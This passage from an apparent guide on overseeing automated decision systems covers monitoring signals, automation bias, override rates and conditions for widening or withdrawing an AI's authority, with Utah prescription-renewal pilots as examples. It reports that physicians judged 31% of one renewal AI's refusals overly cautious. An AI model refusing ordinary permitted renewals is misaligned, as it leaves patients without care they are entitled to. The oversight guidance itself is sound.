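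Neither pilot has a randomised comparison group, so neither can show whether patients do better or worse than with ordinary care. Doctors make mistakes too, and Doctronic points out in its proposal that they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. The state could randomly assign willing patients to either the AI or a clinic, then compare side effects, gaps in treatment and overdue blood tests.

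Both pilots concern treatment, so they are more useful as examples of staged release than as evidence about diagnosis.

### What to monitor

| Signal | Pattern | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides by direction | Loan officers refuse more applicants whom the machine would approve | The officers see a new risk, or they fear blame for defaults |
| Review time | Reviews get faster, even on difficult cases | Reviewers have more practice, or they have stopped looking |
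| Errors on seeded cases | Errors rise only where the machine's output is wrong | Automation bias |
| | Errors rise on all cases | Fatigue, a heavier workload or harder seeded cases |
| Machine scores | More cases get high scores | A real increase, new equipment or a data fault |
| Errors by subgroup | One group's errors rise while the average stays level | New slang or a new kind of case, or chance in a small group |

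Lenders need to track early outcomes, such as missed first payments, as well as credit scores. Lending can be risky even when scores are steady, as the inflated scores of the pandemic showed.

Checking many signals produces false alarms. An organisation that checks five signals for each of ten groups every week makes 50 comparisons, and at the usual 5% standard, two or three will look unusual by chance. If it acts only on results that chance would produce once in 1,000 comparisons, it will have a false alarm about every 20 weeks, but it will take longer to notice small changes.

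### When overrides fall

Suppose reviewers override the machine on 100 of 1,000 cases in the first month and 60 of 1,000 six months later. This drop could have three causes.

| | First month | Reviewers learned | Reviewers stopped checking | Machine improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine errors | 50 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Errors overridden | 35 | 38 | 10 | 10 |
| Correct outputs overridden | 65 | 22 | 50 | 50 |
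| All overrides | 100 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Correct final decisions | 920 | 966 | 910 | 945 |

To tell these explanations apart, the organisation needs to check the cases where reviewers accepted the machine's output. If experts judge a random 300 of those cases without seeing the output, they should find about five errors in the first month. Six months later, they should find about four if reviewers have learned, 13 if reviewers have stopped checking and two if the machine has improved. Running the current machine on a stored set of old cases shows whether the machine has changed.

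Adding test cases with a wrong machine output is a faster way to check whether reviewers have learned where the machine goes wrong, provided that nobody can act on those cases. Reviewers who have learned this will still catch most of the errors. Review times also help, since these reviewers tend to stay slow on the kinds of cases the machine gets wrong and speed up on others.

### Conditions for changing the machine's authority

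An organisation should write its conditions before it sees the results, when nobody yet has a reason to relax them. The conditions for a machine that decides some cases alone might look like this.

| Change | Example of a condition |
|---|---|
| Widen its authority | 3,000 randomly chosen decisions without a serious error, and no group with clearly more errors than under human reviewers |
| Narrow it | Errors in the random sample above the agreed limit for two weeks, or scores outside the range seen in testing |
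| Withdraw it | A serious error that nobody can explain, a failure of the monitoring, or clearly more harm than people cause alone |

Utah's renewal pilot had weaker conditions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for its suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce declined in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still checking every renewal, and added that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. But the draft agreement lists benchmarks, such as agreement with physicians, without giving the scores needed to pass. The acne pilot improves on this with a 95% target and a contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), that forbids the company to limit its liability for harm in its terms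 of service. The state has also added outside evaluators to its health pilots, according to Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026).

The conditions also have to cover retaking a failed test. An app with a true agreement rate of 92% has an 18% chance of passing a single test on 100 prescriptions, but a 55% chance of passing at least once in four attempts. A second attempt should therefore require a larger sample.

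After a significant update, the machine should repeat retrospective testing and silent running, because its clean record was set by the old version. Physicians judged 31% of Doctronic's refusals to renew to be overly cautious, and the company told Fierce Healthcare that it can tune the system to approve more. The tuned system would approve cases that the old one refused, so the earlier agreement rate would provide no evidence about those cases.

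The machine's authority should be quick to narrow, and software can often narrow it automatically. Widening it should require approval from someone who doesn't gain from the machine handling more cases, and should be slow enough for delayed harm to appear. Meta moved half of its review requests to language models within months, which was too fast to meet that standard.

### Keeping people who can take over

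An organisation can withdraw the machine only if people can do its work. In a breast screening programme, they probably can. If the programme screens 100,000 women a year and the machine clears 57% of them, returning to two readers would add 114,000 readings a year. At the German average of 39 seconds each, that is about 24 hours of reading a week, shared among all the programme's radiologists.

A large platform can't do the same. TikTok removed about 98 million uploads automatically in the EU in the first half of 2026. At one minute per upload, checking them would take about 1,500 moderators working every day, and those moderators would still depend on software to find the posts. A platform's fallback therefore has to be mostly software, such as the previous version of the model, a higher threshold for removal, or warnings instead of deletions. People can then concentrate on threats and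 other urgent cases.

Reviewers also need regular, unaided practice on the cases the machine normally decides. Once or twice a year, the organisation could switch the machine off at one site for a day and measure the errors and the backlog. If staff need three weeks to clear that backlog, the organisation should train more people before it gives the machine more cases.
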